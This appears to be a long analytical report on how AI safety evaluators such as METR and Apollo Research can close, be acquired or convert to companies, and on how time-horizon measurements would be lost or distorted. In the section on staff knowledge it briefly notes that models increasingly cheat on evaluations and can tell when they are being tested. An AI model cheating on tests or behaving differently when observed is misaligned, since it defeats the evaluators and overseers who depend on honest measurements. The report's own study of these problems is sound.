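An organisation with a short runway might still survive if another funder can decide quickly. CAIP asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and several smaller funders, and all of them turned it down or did not reply. The only one of the four largest AI safety funders left was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money could not arrive before the autumn.

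According to Green-Lowe, none of the funders that refused could give him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said other opportunities looked more promising, or that they no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding, so they may not have judged it independently.

The funders may still have been right. CAIP had hired quickly, some employees did not suit their roles, and two founding members left early after disagreements about its direction. Green-Lowe could point to 406 meetings with congressional offices, but until a law passes it is very hard to tell how much difference such meetings make. Most foundations also find it harder to fund lobbying than research, because American law treats lobbying groups differently from ordinary charities, though an evaluator would not have this problem.

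When CAIP closed, evaluators lost an advocate for a law that would have given them customers who couldn't simply stop commissioning audits after a critical report. The law, CAIP's main proposal, would have required the most advanced AI systems to pass private audits and let a government office block a release if the audit was inadequate.

Arkose closed in 2025 after a similar series of refusals. It was a small nonprofit that contacted experienced machine learning researchers to talk one-on-one about working on AI safety. In an earlier appeal, Arkose warned that it might have to shut down within weeks and said several funders had told it that it narrowly missed their standards.

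A nonprofit that falls slightly below every funder's standard gets no grants, whereas a shop that is slightly worse than its rivals loses only a few customers. If the funders have similar tastes, a small change in their opinions can take the nonprofit from full funding to none.

In its closing announcement, Arkose wrote that over the past year it had applied to all the major funders interested in its kind of work, and to several minor ones. It received "little to no feedback", and it didn't want to change its whole programme to please them with so little time left. Arkose had held calls with 311 professionals. Only 52% gave feedback, and 78% of those, or about 126 people, said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. They answered immediately after the call, when it was too early to know what they would do. A funder could reasonably want better evidence, but Arkose needed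 to know that a year earlier to have time to act on it.

When CAIP and Arkose closed in 2025, funders still had money for AI safety. That year FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research, gathered more than $30 million in commitments, enough to cover CAIP's minimum budget for almost 19 years. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. Funders preferred to spend their money elsewhere, so more funding for the field won't necessarily protect an evaluator that falls out of favour with them.

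### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford closed although donors still wanted to support it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study the biggest risks and opportunities facing humanity, and it did much to make the dangers of advanced AI an academic subject. It had several funders, including Elon Musk, the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*.

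All of that money had to pass through the university. According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its final report, quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, attributes the departure of lead researchers and a promising group of younger ones to the freeze.

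*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes how the freeze and the bureaucracy affected FHI's work. An FHI researcher had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered to pay, but the extension never happened because accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, partly because the money was for hiring outside software engineers. FHI's staff jokingly defined a unit of effort, "the Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account.

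Oxford had its own complaints about FHI, whose staff travelled without filling in risk assessments and once left the faculty to pay for a guest's forgotten SIM card. A former member wrote that FHI suffered heavily for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and told Bostrom in a letter that he had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. When FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more independence, the request was poorly received. Ough reports that Bostrom wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

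The runway formula does not account for this risk. FHI could not have hired anyone, however much money its donors had promised. A young evaluator's fiscal sponsor could also stop it from operating, even if its donors were still willing to fund it, because the sponsor had lost patience with the project or feared a lawsuit from a developer. METR removed this danger when it became a separate nonprofit in 2023. FHI could not easily have done the same, because it would have had to leave the university, and its place there had been part of its appeal to researchers.

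### Closing with money in the bank

Companies can close long before they run out of money. Yupp let people compare AI models for free by sending one question to several models and picking the best answer. Users earned rewards for their choices, and developers could use the resulting data to train and evaluate their models. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) reported that the company launched on 13 June 2025 with more than 500 models and $33 million. The lead investor was a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its article *Investing in Yupp* argues that blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, would make it easier to reward users and assure developers that the data was reliable.

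Yupp announced in 2026 that it was shutting down. ChainCatcher's *The AI model evaluation platform Yupp will cease operations* reports that users could not start new conversations and had 15 days to download their data. Yupp's chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, said it was better to admit early that something wasn't working than to continue on an unpromising path. Infinity Compliance quotes him as saying Yupp would "return the remaining money to our investors".

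Closing Yupp was probably a responsible decision. Its 45 investors got some of their money back, and its founders did not spend years on a product they had stopped believing in. But the closure should worry anyone who sees investment as the answer to evaluators' dependence on donors. A nonprofit with money and a useful public role would normally keep working, whereas an investor-backed evaluator in the same position can close because it is not growing fast enough. The public lost little when Yupp closed, because it measured which answers people liked, and many websites can do that. The public would have lost more if Yupp had been the only organisation testing whether models could break into computer networks.

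### The FTX collapse

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its customers could not get their deposits back. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had given large sums to charity, including to work on AI safety and pandemics. Many nonprofits lost the FTX money they were still expecting and had to consider whether they could keep what they had already received.

The journalism nonprofit ProPublica (2022) had received $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. It gave up the remaining $3.4 million and promised to return the first instalment, which it formally agreed to do in November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University also decided to return the roughly $5.5 million it had received from FTX-related organisations, mostly for pandemic research. Stanford could easily afford this, but repaying that much might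 have forced a small evaluator to close.

An evaluator that has to return a funder's money loses reserves as well as income, so both halves of the runway formula change. Suppose the funder that provides 80% of the invented evaluator's income turns out to be a fraud, and $1 million of the evaluator's $3 million in reserves came from that funder. Losing the income alone would leave a runway of 7.5 months, and returning the $1 million cuts that to 5. Setting aside another $1 million for winding down leaves 2.5 months. The evaluator will also be applying to new funders at the same time as every other organisation that relied on the same donor.

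FTX's grantees included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Barnes had just begun the evaluation project that later became METR. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier that year. It believed that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if it did not legally, so it set the full amount aside until it was clear how to return it. In 2024, ARC gave the money to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

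ARC described its decision to return the grant as straightforward, because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters who were happy to replace it. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. Those organisations would have had to raise more money to repay them.

Open Philanthropy, another of ARC's supporters, had already funded it in March 2022 and then recommended another $1.25 million over two years for general support. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* dates this second grant to the month of FTX's collapse. The sums match exactly, but that may be a coincidence. More importantly, ARC had a second rich funder that already knew its work and did not depend on cryptocurrency. If FTX had been ARC's only large donor, METR's predecessor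 might have lost its host organisation within months of starting, although Barnes could perhaps have found another.

### Emergency appeals

When the usual funders refuse or take too long, an organisation can tell the public that it is about to close. This can bring in new donors quickly, but it also warns employees, partners and other funders. Green-Lowe had encouraged some of CAIP's staff to look for other jobs, and he expected to replace several of them even if donors rescued CAIP. CAIP's website accepted donations of up to $10,000, so covering its minimum budget would have required fourteen people to give the maximum every month, or a few much richer donors to call him directly.

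Apart Research's work was closer to evaluation than that of the organisations that closed. It runs weekend research competitions and helps the most promising participants turn their ideas into papers. In 2025, it asked for $954,800 on Manifund to keep going, with a deadline of 30 June. By its own account, its funding was more varied than that of most organisations in its position, but this had not kept it out of financial trouble.

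Manifund returns donors' money if a project does not raise a minimum amount, to protect them from paying for a project that never starts. Apart's minimum was only $10,000, about 1% of what it wanted, so donors could easily have reached it and still seen Apart close. A much higher minimum would have protected them better, but Apart would have received nothing if it fell slightly short.

Apart Research appealed to donors partly on the grounds that other organisations needed it. It gave the example of an entrepreneur who took part in a competition it ran with METR in March 2024 and then joined METR's technical staff, largely because of that event. Even an evaluator with plenty of money could therefore suffer if an organisation that helps it recruit has funding problems.

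Apart Research survived. It later reported that it was working at full capacity, and it asked for gifts of between $1,000 and $12,500 to take on more people. Its public appeal to stay open must have helped to some extent, but it is unknown how much of the money came from the public rather than from large funders who gave once they saw it might close. Arkose and CAIP also made public appeals, but both closed.

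### Has any frontier evaluator closed for lack of money?

No organisation that mainly tests frontier models for dangers is publicly known to have closed because it ran out of money. AI Safety Support, CAIP, Arkose and FHI did not test frontier models. FHI came closest, because one of its researchers, Owain Evans, helped create a benchmark of AI truthfulness that developers still use. But FHI was a research institute that studied subjects ranging from pandemics to life on other planets, and its role did not include evaluating developers' new models.

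The closures still show that a nonprofit can run out of money while a funder is deciding, that many funders can refuse it in the same year, and that an unfriendly host can close it while donors are waiting to give. All of this could also happen to an organisation that tests AI models. The closures don't show how likely it is to happen to METR. Unlike CAIP, METR had large commitments from donors by late 2026 and was doing work that developers had publicly said they wanted.

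The lack of closures among evaluators is also weaker evidence of a low closure risk than it seems. Suppose ten evaluators have each existed for three years. If each had a 5% chance of closing each year, there would be about a 21% chance of seeing no closures, so that result wouldn't be very surprising. But at that rate, an evaluator would have a 40% chance of closing within ten years. If the annual risk were 10%, the chance of seeing no closures in the first three years would be only 4%. Such a short record therefore suggests that the risk isn't very high, but it can't show whether the risk is small or moderate.

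Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats every evaluator and every year as a separate test. Most of these organisations have operated through the same few years, when the AI industry boomed and funding for AI safety grew. They also share some funders, so one crash could endanger several of them at once, even after years without a closure. FTX's grantees, for example, would have had an excellent record in October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed.

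Some failures also leave no public record. CAIP and Arkose explained why they were closing, but a two-person evaluation project that never got its first grant would have little reason to announce its end. People who do explain a closure usually don't know why funders refused them, since funders rarely say. An evaluator can also stop testing models without closing, if a buyer takes it over and gives its researchers other work.

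## What happens when an evaluator is bought, merged or turned into a company?

An evaluator can lose its independence without running short of money. A developer or a security company can buy it, a developer can hire its staff away, or its leaders can turn it from a charity into a company. These changes have very different effects on the evaluator's customers and its published work.

The known purchases mostly involve commercial testing tools, which businesses use on their own AI products. A bank, for instance, might use one to find out whether someone could trick its chatbot into revealing account details. Safety evaluators like METR test other companies' models for dangers and tell the public what they find. No developer is known to have bought such an evaluator, but the sales of testing companies give some idea of what a buyer might do with one.

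### When a developer buys the test

Promptfoo makes software that attacks a company's AI application as a hacker would and reports where it fails. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo. The company had only 23 staff, but more than 350,000 developers had used its software by then, according to its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million and that investors had reportedly valued it at $86 million in July 2025. OpenAI did not disclose the price.

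OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. Both companies promised to keep developing the free, open-source version, and Webster and D'Angelo added that it would still work with models from many developers. Promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI* now describes the company as part of OpenAI and the software as still open source.

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it was winding down its own competing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. According to its customer guide (OpenAI, 2026), customers have to recreate their tests by hand, and some scores may not match the old ones. A business that had tracked its chatbot's score for a year might therefore be unable to tell whether a change after the switch came from the chatbot or from the new software.

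A business that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now relies on a tool OpenAI owns. This is less worrying because the code is open source, so anyone can inspect it for bias, or copy it and keep developing it if OpenAI loses interest. Open-source code gives less protection against neglect, because Promptfoo's engineers work for OpenAI and could keep the tool working well with OpenAI's models while support for other companies' models slowly fell behind. Customers would probably notice, since they run the tests themselves. Readers of a safety report can't rerun METR's tests on an unreleased model, so a developer buying METR would do far more damage.

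#### Meta's half of Scale AI

A developer can also buy part of an evaluator. In June 2025, Meta paid around $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's main business was labelling training data for developers, but it also published the SEAL leaderboards, which ranked models from Meta and its rivals.

Scale AI had funded and developed the tests behind these rankings itself, and it kept them private so that developers could not train their models on the answers. This made the rankings harder to cheat, but readers had to trust Scale, which after the deal was almost half owned by one of the ranked developers.

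Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so Meta can't use them to overrule Scale's managers. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised on Scale's behalf that Meta would not see Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said much the same in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). But his predecessor, Alexandr Wang, had just left to work for Meta and knew a great deal about Scale's business with Meta's competitors.

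Some of those competitors soon moved to leave Scale. Right after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer had signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. About a week later, Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was ending that work and that Google also planned to leave. OpenAI may have had other reasons as well, but the deal had raised concerns that Meta might learn about its rivals' work, and customers cannot easily check whether a promise of confidentiality is being kept.

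The leaderboards continued after these relationships ended. In September 2025, Scale launched a ranking based on votes from users in more than 100 countries (Bloomberg, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). In March 2026, it expanded its evaluation lab into a larger research group. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) presented the group as a continuation of the same work.

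By autumn 2026, Scale Labs had evaluated more than 100 models. Meta's models held the top two places on its test of how well a model supports a person in crisis, while models from Google and OpenAI held the top three on a test of visual reasoning. On the crisis test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 88.4 and the newer Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9, an unlikely result if Scale were falsifying scores to help Meta. These two rankings therefore show no sign of cheating, but Scale could still favour Meta without changing any scores, by choosing to test subjects in which Meta's models do well.

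### When a security company buys it

Computer security companies have bought several makers of AI testing tools. Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) describes its purchase of Robust Intelligence, in which it had already invested. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, whose chief executive then became a vice president at Palo Alto Networks (*Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle*, 2025). F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which had raised a little over $40 million from investors. Check Point (2025) announced a deal to buy Lakera without giving a price, but CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives an estimate of $300 million.

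In all of these deals, the buyer planned to make the product part of its own range:

| Company | Buyer | Date | Where the product went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed September 2024 | Cisco Security Cloud |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed July 2025 | Prisma AIRS |
| Lakera | Check Point | Agreed September 2025 | Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security |
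| CalypsoAI | F5 | Agreed 2025, since completed | F5's application security platform |

Customers of these companies could mostly expect the service to continue under another name. Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI* reports that F5 introduced a new product, F5 AI Guardrails, when it completed the purchase. The public probably lost little, because such companies work mainly for paying customers, who want to know about their own systems.

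None of the four buyers is a frontier developer, so the tools they bought don't grade their owners' models. When F5 announced its purchase, it quoted the research firm Gartner's advice that businesses should stay independent of any single model provider. A customer worried about OpenAI owning Promptfoo could reasonably prefer F5's product.

But a security company has its own conflict of interest. CalypsoAI's software tries more than 10,000 new attack prompts a month and produces a risk score. F5 also sells the guardrails that are supposed to reduce the risk, so it makes more money if the score frightens customers. That gives it a reason to exaggerate the risk, whereas an assessor paid by the developer it assesses is under pressure to reassure. An evaluator owned by a security company might therefore be quite willing to publish bad news about OpenAI, but readers would have to wonder whether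 it had overstated the problem.

### When only the people move

AI developers sometimes want a company's staff but not its product. Context.ai sold software for evaluating AI models and had raised $3.5 million. McKay reports in *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts* that the company's founders joined OpenAI to work on evaluations and that the company planned to wind down its products.

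Humanloop, a British company whose platform helped businesses test and compare models, ended in a similar way. In July 2025 it told customers that it had entered "a process to be acquired" and would close, and its three founders then joined Anthropic. Humanloop (2025) called this "our acquisition", but City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* reports that Anthropic said it had bought neither the company nor its intellectual property.

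OpenAI bought Promptfoo's software and so had a reason to maintain it, but Anthropic had no such reason to keep Humanloop's platform running. This difference mattered to Humanloop's customers, who included banks and healthcare providers. Humanloop stopped charging them on 30 July and shut the platform on 8 September, after which all data on it became permanently inaccessible. Customers that missed the deadline lost their records of how their AI systems had performed.

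Hiring its staff is also the easiest way for a developer to absorb a nonprofit evaluator. METR has no shares, so nobody can buy it. But Anthropic wouldn't need METR's permission to offer jobs to the six METR employees now working inside Anthropic. If all six accepted, METR would lose the equivalent of about a quarter of its listed technical staff, and these are the people who know the most about Anthropic. There is no sign that Anthropic plans this, and METR could use its new money to hire replacements, though they would need time to learn the work.

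An evaluator could ask its staff to wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed, which would make them less likely to soften a report in the hope of being hired. But METR already struggles to recruit, and some good candidates would refuse a job that kept them from moving straight to the best-paid employers in their field.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research changed its legal form without being bought. Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). It said it would struggle to meet fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations as a nonprofit. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

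The argument about scale looks weaker now than it did in January. Seven months later, METR announced commitments of around $71 million, so a nonprofit evaluator can evidently raise a lot of money. But Apollo couldn't have counted on that, and donors willing to support one evaluator on this scale might not support two.

Apollo has a good case for selling products. Its first products were tools that monitor AI coding agents, and businesses that want to know what their agents are doing can pay for them, so there is little reason for a charity to do so. Evaluations done on behalf of the public are harder to sell, and Apollo expected philanthropy to keep paying for its governance work and some of its research. It therefore put its products in a separate arm and promised to keep expanding its research.

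The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round. The other investors include Macroscopic Ventures, which also gives grants for AI safety, so at least one investor has shown that it cares about more than profit. Investors offered more money than Apollo wanted to raise, which probably let it choose those who agreed with its aims. Apollo did not publish how much it raised.

#### Buying the charity's ideas

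The new company needed methods and software that donors had paid for and the nonprofit owned. If the company had taken them for nothing, or bought them for less than they were worth, its shareholders would have gained at the charity's expense. For example, if the property had been worth $2 million and the company had paid $500,000, the shareholders would have gained $1.5 million.

Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and paid the nonprofit that amount. This was a sensible precaution, but the figure is not public, and any such valuation involves a lot of guesswork because tests for scheming are rarely sold. A charity also can't charge for its staff, who are free to move to the new company and are probably worth more to it than the software.

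In January, Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit. It aimed to spend the remaining funds on the nonprofit's mission, such as building up the evaluations field or researching scheming. The sale protects the charity best if someone independent of the company controls that spending. If the nonprofit gave the money to the company as research grants, the company would in effect get its money back. Apollo has not said it will make such grants.

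Donors had at least some warning. Apollo had discussed a possible change of form publicly since 2023, and it says it told foundations too.

### What can a mission director block?

Apollo reserved one of the three seats on its board for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders. It will reserve another if the board grows to six. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, became the first mission director. He has a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations.

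The mandate gives him permission to vote for the mission, but it doesn't give him any extra votes. Apollo did not mention a veto in its announcement. If the board decides by simple majority and everyone votes, a mission director always needs help to stop a proposal:

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Their share of votes | Other directors they need to block a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
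| 3 | 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | 1 |

On a board of four or six, a tied vote defeats a proposal. A board of five protects the mission least, because the second mission seat is added only when the board reaches six. Apollo could stay at five indefinitely.

Kokotajlo would have the most power when the other two directors disagreed. For example, if one were a founder who wanted to publish a damning report and the other an investor who feared losing a customer, he would decide the matter. If both wanted to delay the report, he could only argue, have his objection recorded and threaten to resign.

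A mission director's threat to resign in protest could be quite effective, because much of Apollo's value depends on people believing its findings and such a resignation would seriously harm its reputation. But once he resigned, his successor might be more agreeable. Apollo did not explain who appoints mission directors or who can remove them. If the other directors or the shareholders can replace him at will, the position offers much less protection.

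#### When investors and the mission want different things

Apollo's product arm is a likely source of conflicts of interest. Apollo wants to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which could include the developers whose models it evaluates. If OpenAI became a large customer for Apollo's monitoring tools, Apollo would have a reason to be lenient when evaluating OpenAI's next model, even if OpenAI paid nothing for the evaluation. That arrangement would also fall short of the standard that more than 100 AI researchers proposed in September 2026, under which a frontier developer should do no other significant business with its evaluator.

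Investors could also push Apollo to spend less on research if sales disappointed. A donor can offer some protection by restricting a grant to evaluations, but Apollo could respond by cutting its own spending on them. If Apollo had planned to spend $4 million of its own on research and a donor gave it $1 million for the same work, Apollo could spend $3 million of its own and put the other $1 million into the product. The donor would have to check that total research spending had gone up.

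A developer might also offer to buy the whole company. Promptfoo agreed to join OpenAI eight months after its last funding round, and CalypsoAI sold for roughly four times what it had raised. A similar offer could be very attractive to Apollo's investors and to any employees who owned shares. The other two directors on the board could outvote Kokotajlo. A PBC has to weigh its public purpose against profit, but the directors could argue, perhaps sincerely, that Apollo would do more good inside a rich developer. Webster and D'Angelo gave a similar reason for selling Promptfoo.

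Apollo could close this gap by requiring the mission director's consent for a short list of decisions, such as selling the company to a frontier developer or abandoning public evaluations. The director could then block these decisions alone, however large the board became. In January, Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

Apollo Research has continued its research since the conversion, publishing four pieces between 29 September and 1 October 2026, mostly about how evaluators should work inside developers. In one, it argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Eight months is too short to judge the new structure, which will be tested most when Apollo needs more money and a developer dislikes one of its reports.

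#### Luthien's founders keep the votes

Luthien, a young AI safety organisation, made a similar change in 2026 but divided control differently. Luthien says it had joined Seldon Lab, a startup programme that accepts only for-profit organisations. It was still waiting for the American tax authority to approve its charitable status, and it found grants too slow for a fast-moving market.

Luthien's founders hold shares with seven times the normal voting rights. If they own a fraction f of all shares and everyone else has ordinary ones, the founders have a majority when

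7f > 1 − f

so they need only a little more than one-eighth of the shares, or 12.5%. Investors could own 87% of Luthien and still lose every shareholder vote. That is much stronger protection against investors than one board seat in three, but it offers none against the founders. If they changed their minds about the mission, or wanted to sell, their extra votes would help them do it.

Luthien's charter also allows for a mission director, elected by an outside body. The founders have postponed the appointment and set no deadline for it. They have signed pledges to support the mission, but it would be easier to hold them to those pledges if an independent director were already on the board.

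### Leaving a parent without selling shares

METR, then called ARC Evals, took on no investors when it left its parent charity in 2023. The separation was complete 11 weeks after the announcement. ARC Evals' old web address now leads to METR's list of publications, which goes back to June 2023, before the separation, so readers can still find its early work. Humanloop's customers, by contrast, lost everything they had not copied.

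Apollo and METR both left a host organisation, but they now face different pressures. METR has no shareholders who would gain from a sale and no product whose customers it might offend, but it has to keep persuading donors to give. It could also change form, as Apollo did after more than two years as part of a nonprofit.

### Could nonprofit evaluators merge?

There is no known merger between nonprofit AI evaluators. In November 2026, METR's staff page listed Ryan Greenblatt, who had described himself in June as the chief scientist of Redwood Research. That is the closest thing to a hint of a merger, but one person's name on a staff page is not evidence of one. In October, METR still described its joint test of OpenAI's monitoring systems as the work of one METR employee and one from Redwood.

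A merger could help two small evaluators share the cost of security, accounting and fundraising. It could also save one that was about to run out of money, if the other had enough for both. But the public would lose a second opinion. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If they merge and test the model only once, the chance of missing it rises to 20%, or less if the larger team is better than either was alone.

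Merging two evaluators might not make their income safer. If the same foundation pays most of both evaluators' costs, the merged organisation will depend on it just as heavily. The foundation might also decide that one organisation needs less money than two.

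## What would be lost if an evaluator closed?

If METR closed, people could still read its reports and run most of its software. But its access to unreleased models would end immediately, and its best-known measurements would be out of date within months. How much another organisation could rebuild would depend mainly on what METR's agreements let it hand over and whether its staff stayed in the field.

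### What would survive

Published work would survive best. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR puts its analysis code and raw time-horizon results online, so anyone can copy them. Outsiders already use this kind of data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks with methods that made fewer assumptions than METR's, and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Researchers could keep reanalysing the data long after METR closed, but they couldn't add a new model without the tasks.

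METR keeps some tasks private, because a developer could train a model on the answers if they leaked. When it tests an open model through an outside host, the host must not store any of the data. An evaluator that closed would have to find someone to protect its private tasks just as carefully. If it published them, future scores on those tasks would soon become meaningless, and if it deleted them, nobody could add new scores to the series.

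Even well-guarded tasks don't stay useful for long. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, but wrote in its February progress report that the best models could already solve almost everything in it (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. A successor that received these tasks a year after METR closed could use them mainly to test old or weak models.

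The human completion times are just numbers in a file, so they would survive too, but producing comparable new ones would be harder. METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and a successor might hire faster or slower people. When METR (2026) introduced the larger suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take a human at least eight hours, and it estimated the rest.

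The evaluator's access to developers would probably be lost entirely. Outside evaluators' access still depends on company policies, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Even with METR's tasks and money, a successor would have only the trust it had earned itself.

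Confidential evidence is the hardest thing to replace. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic drew on internal test scores, information about how the company trains its models, and staff interviews. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. If METR closed and its researchers took other jobs, no outsider could explain or correct the 80% figure. Another evaluator could repeat the study, but if it got 50%, readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed or the two teams had judged the evidence differently.

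#### What the staff know

Measuring a time horizon involves a lot of judgement. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and fix any trivial failures. It then runs the model six times on each of the real tasks, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take a day, but the software breaks or tasks need repairs, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

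A new team could follow written instructions for most of this but would have trouble recognising a new way of cheating. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and can tell when someone is testing them, so people who had seen many such runs would need to keep updating the instructions.

AI can't yet fill the gap that a closed evaluator would leave. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest capability update, which included tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own employees score them, and that the employees considered none of them useful. This suggests that evaluators still need human designers, but the result depends on the opinions of particular people at METR, and a successor's staff might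 have rated the designs more highly.

### Why a successor could not simply continue the line

METR designed the time horizon to keep one line going across many tests, because scores on a harder replacement benchmark aren't comparable with the old ones, as Second Thoughts explains. For each model, METR fits a curve that can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human expert time t, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which that chance is one half), and b measures how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

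Under this formula, the choice of human experts affects h. If a successor's experts took twice as long on every task, every t would double, and so would h, even with the same models and tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would rise from 320 minutes to 640. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, so a chart that joined the two sets of results would falsely show about three months of progress.

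An error like that would at least affect every model equally. New tasks don't. METR's change of suite in January 2026 provides unusually good evidence of this, because METR measured some models both before and after. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, taking the total from 170 to 228:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
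| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) | 320 minutes (5 hours 20 minutes) | +11% |

If METR had closed after testing GPT-5 on the old suite, and a successor had started with Opus 4.5 on the new one, their combined results would show the time horizon growing by a factor of 2.3 between the two models. With both models tested on the new suite, it grew by a factor of only 1.5. The successor couldn't correct this with a single conversion factor, because the new result is 1.55 times the old one for GPT-5, 1.11 times for Opus 4.5 and 0.42 times for GPT-4.

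The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one. The two estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible, and METR had tested fewer models on the new suite. But they differed even though METR produced both, using the same general method and most of the same tasks. A successor that started afresh could easily get a bigger difference.

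#### What overlap testing would involve

To connect its results to METR's, a successor would have to run the old and new tests on the same models, changing one thing at a time. METR had to do some of this itself when it changed both its tasks and its testing platform, replacing Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, with Inspect, a free platform from Britain's AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks using both platforms, and three models on the new tasks using both platforms.

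On the new tasks, the platforms gave nearly the same horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. The differences were larger on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, though with wide margins of error. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR concluded that new tasks and random noise explained most of the changes in its estimates, and the platform only a small share.

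A new organisation would need two more comparisons. Its own human experts would have to attempt some of METR's old tasks, to show whether they were faster or slower than METR's experts. It would also have to analyse one set of results with both organisations' statistical methods. METR (2026) explained in a March note that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it went from 320 minutes to 256, twice the change from replacing the tasks.

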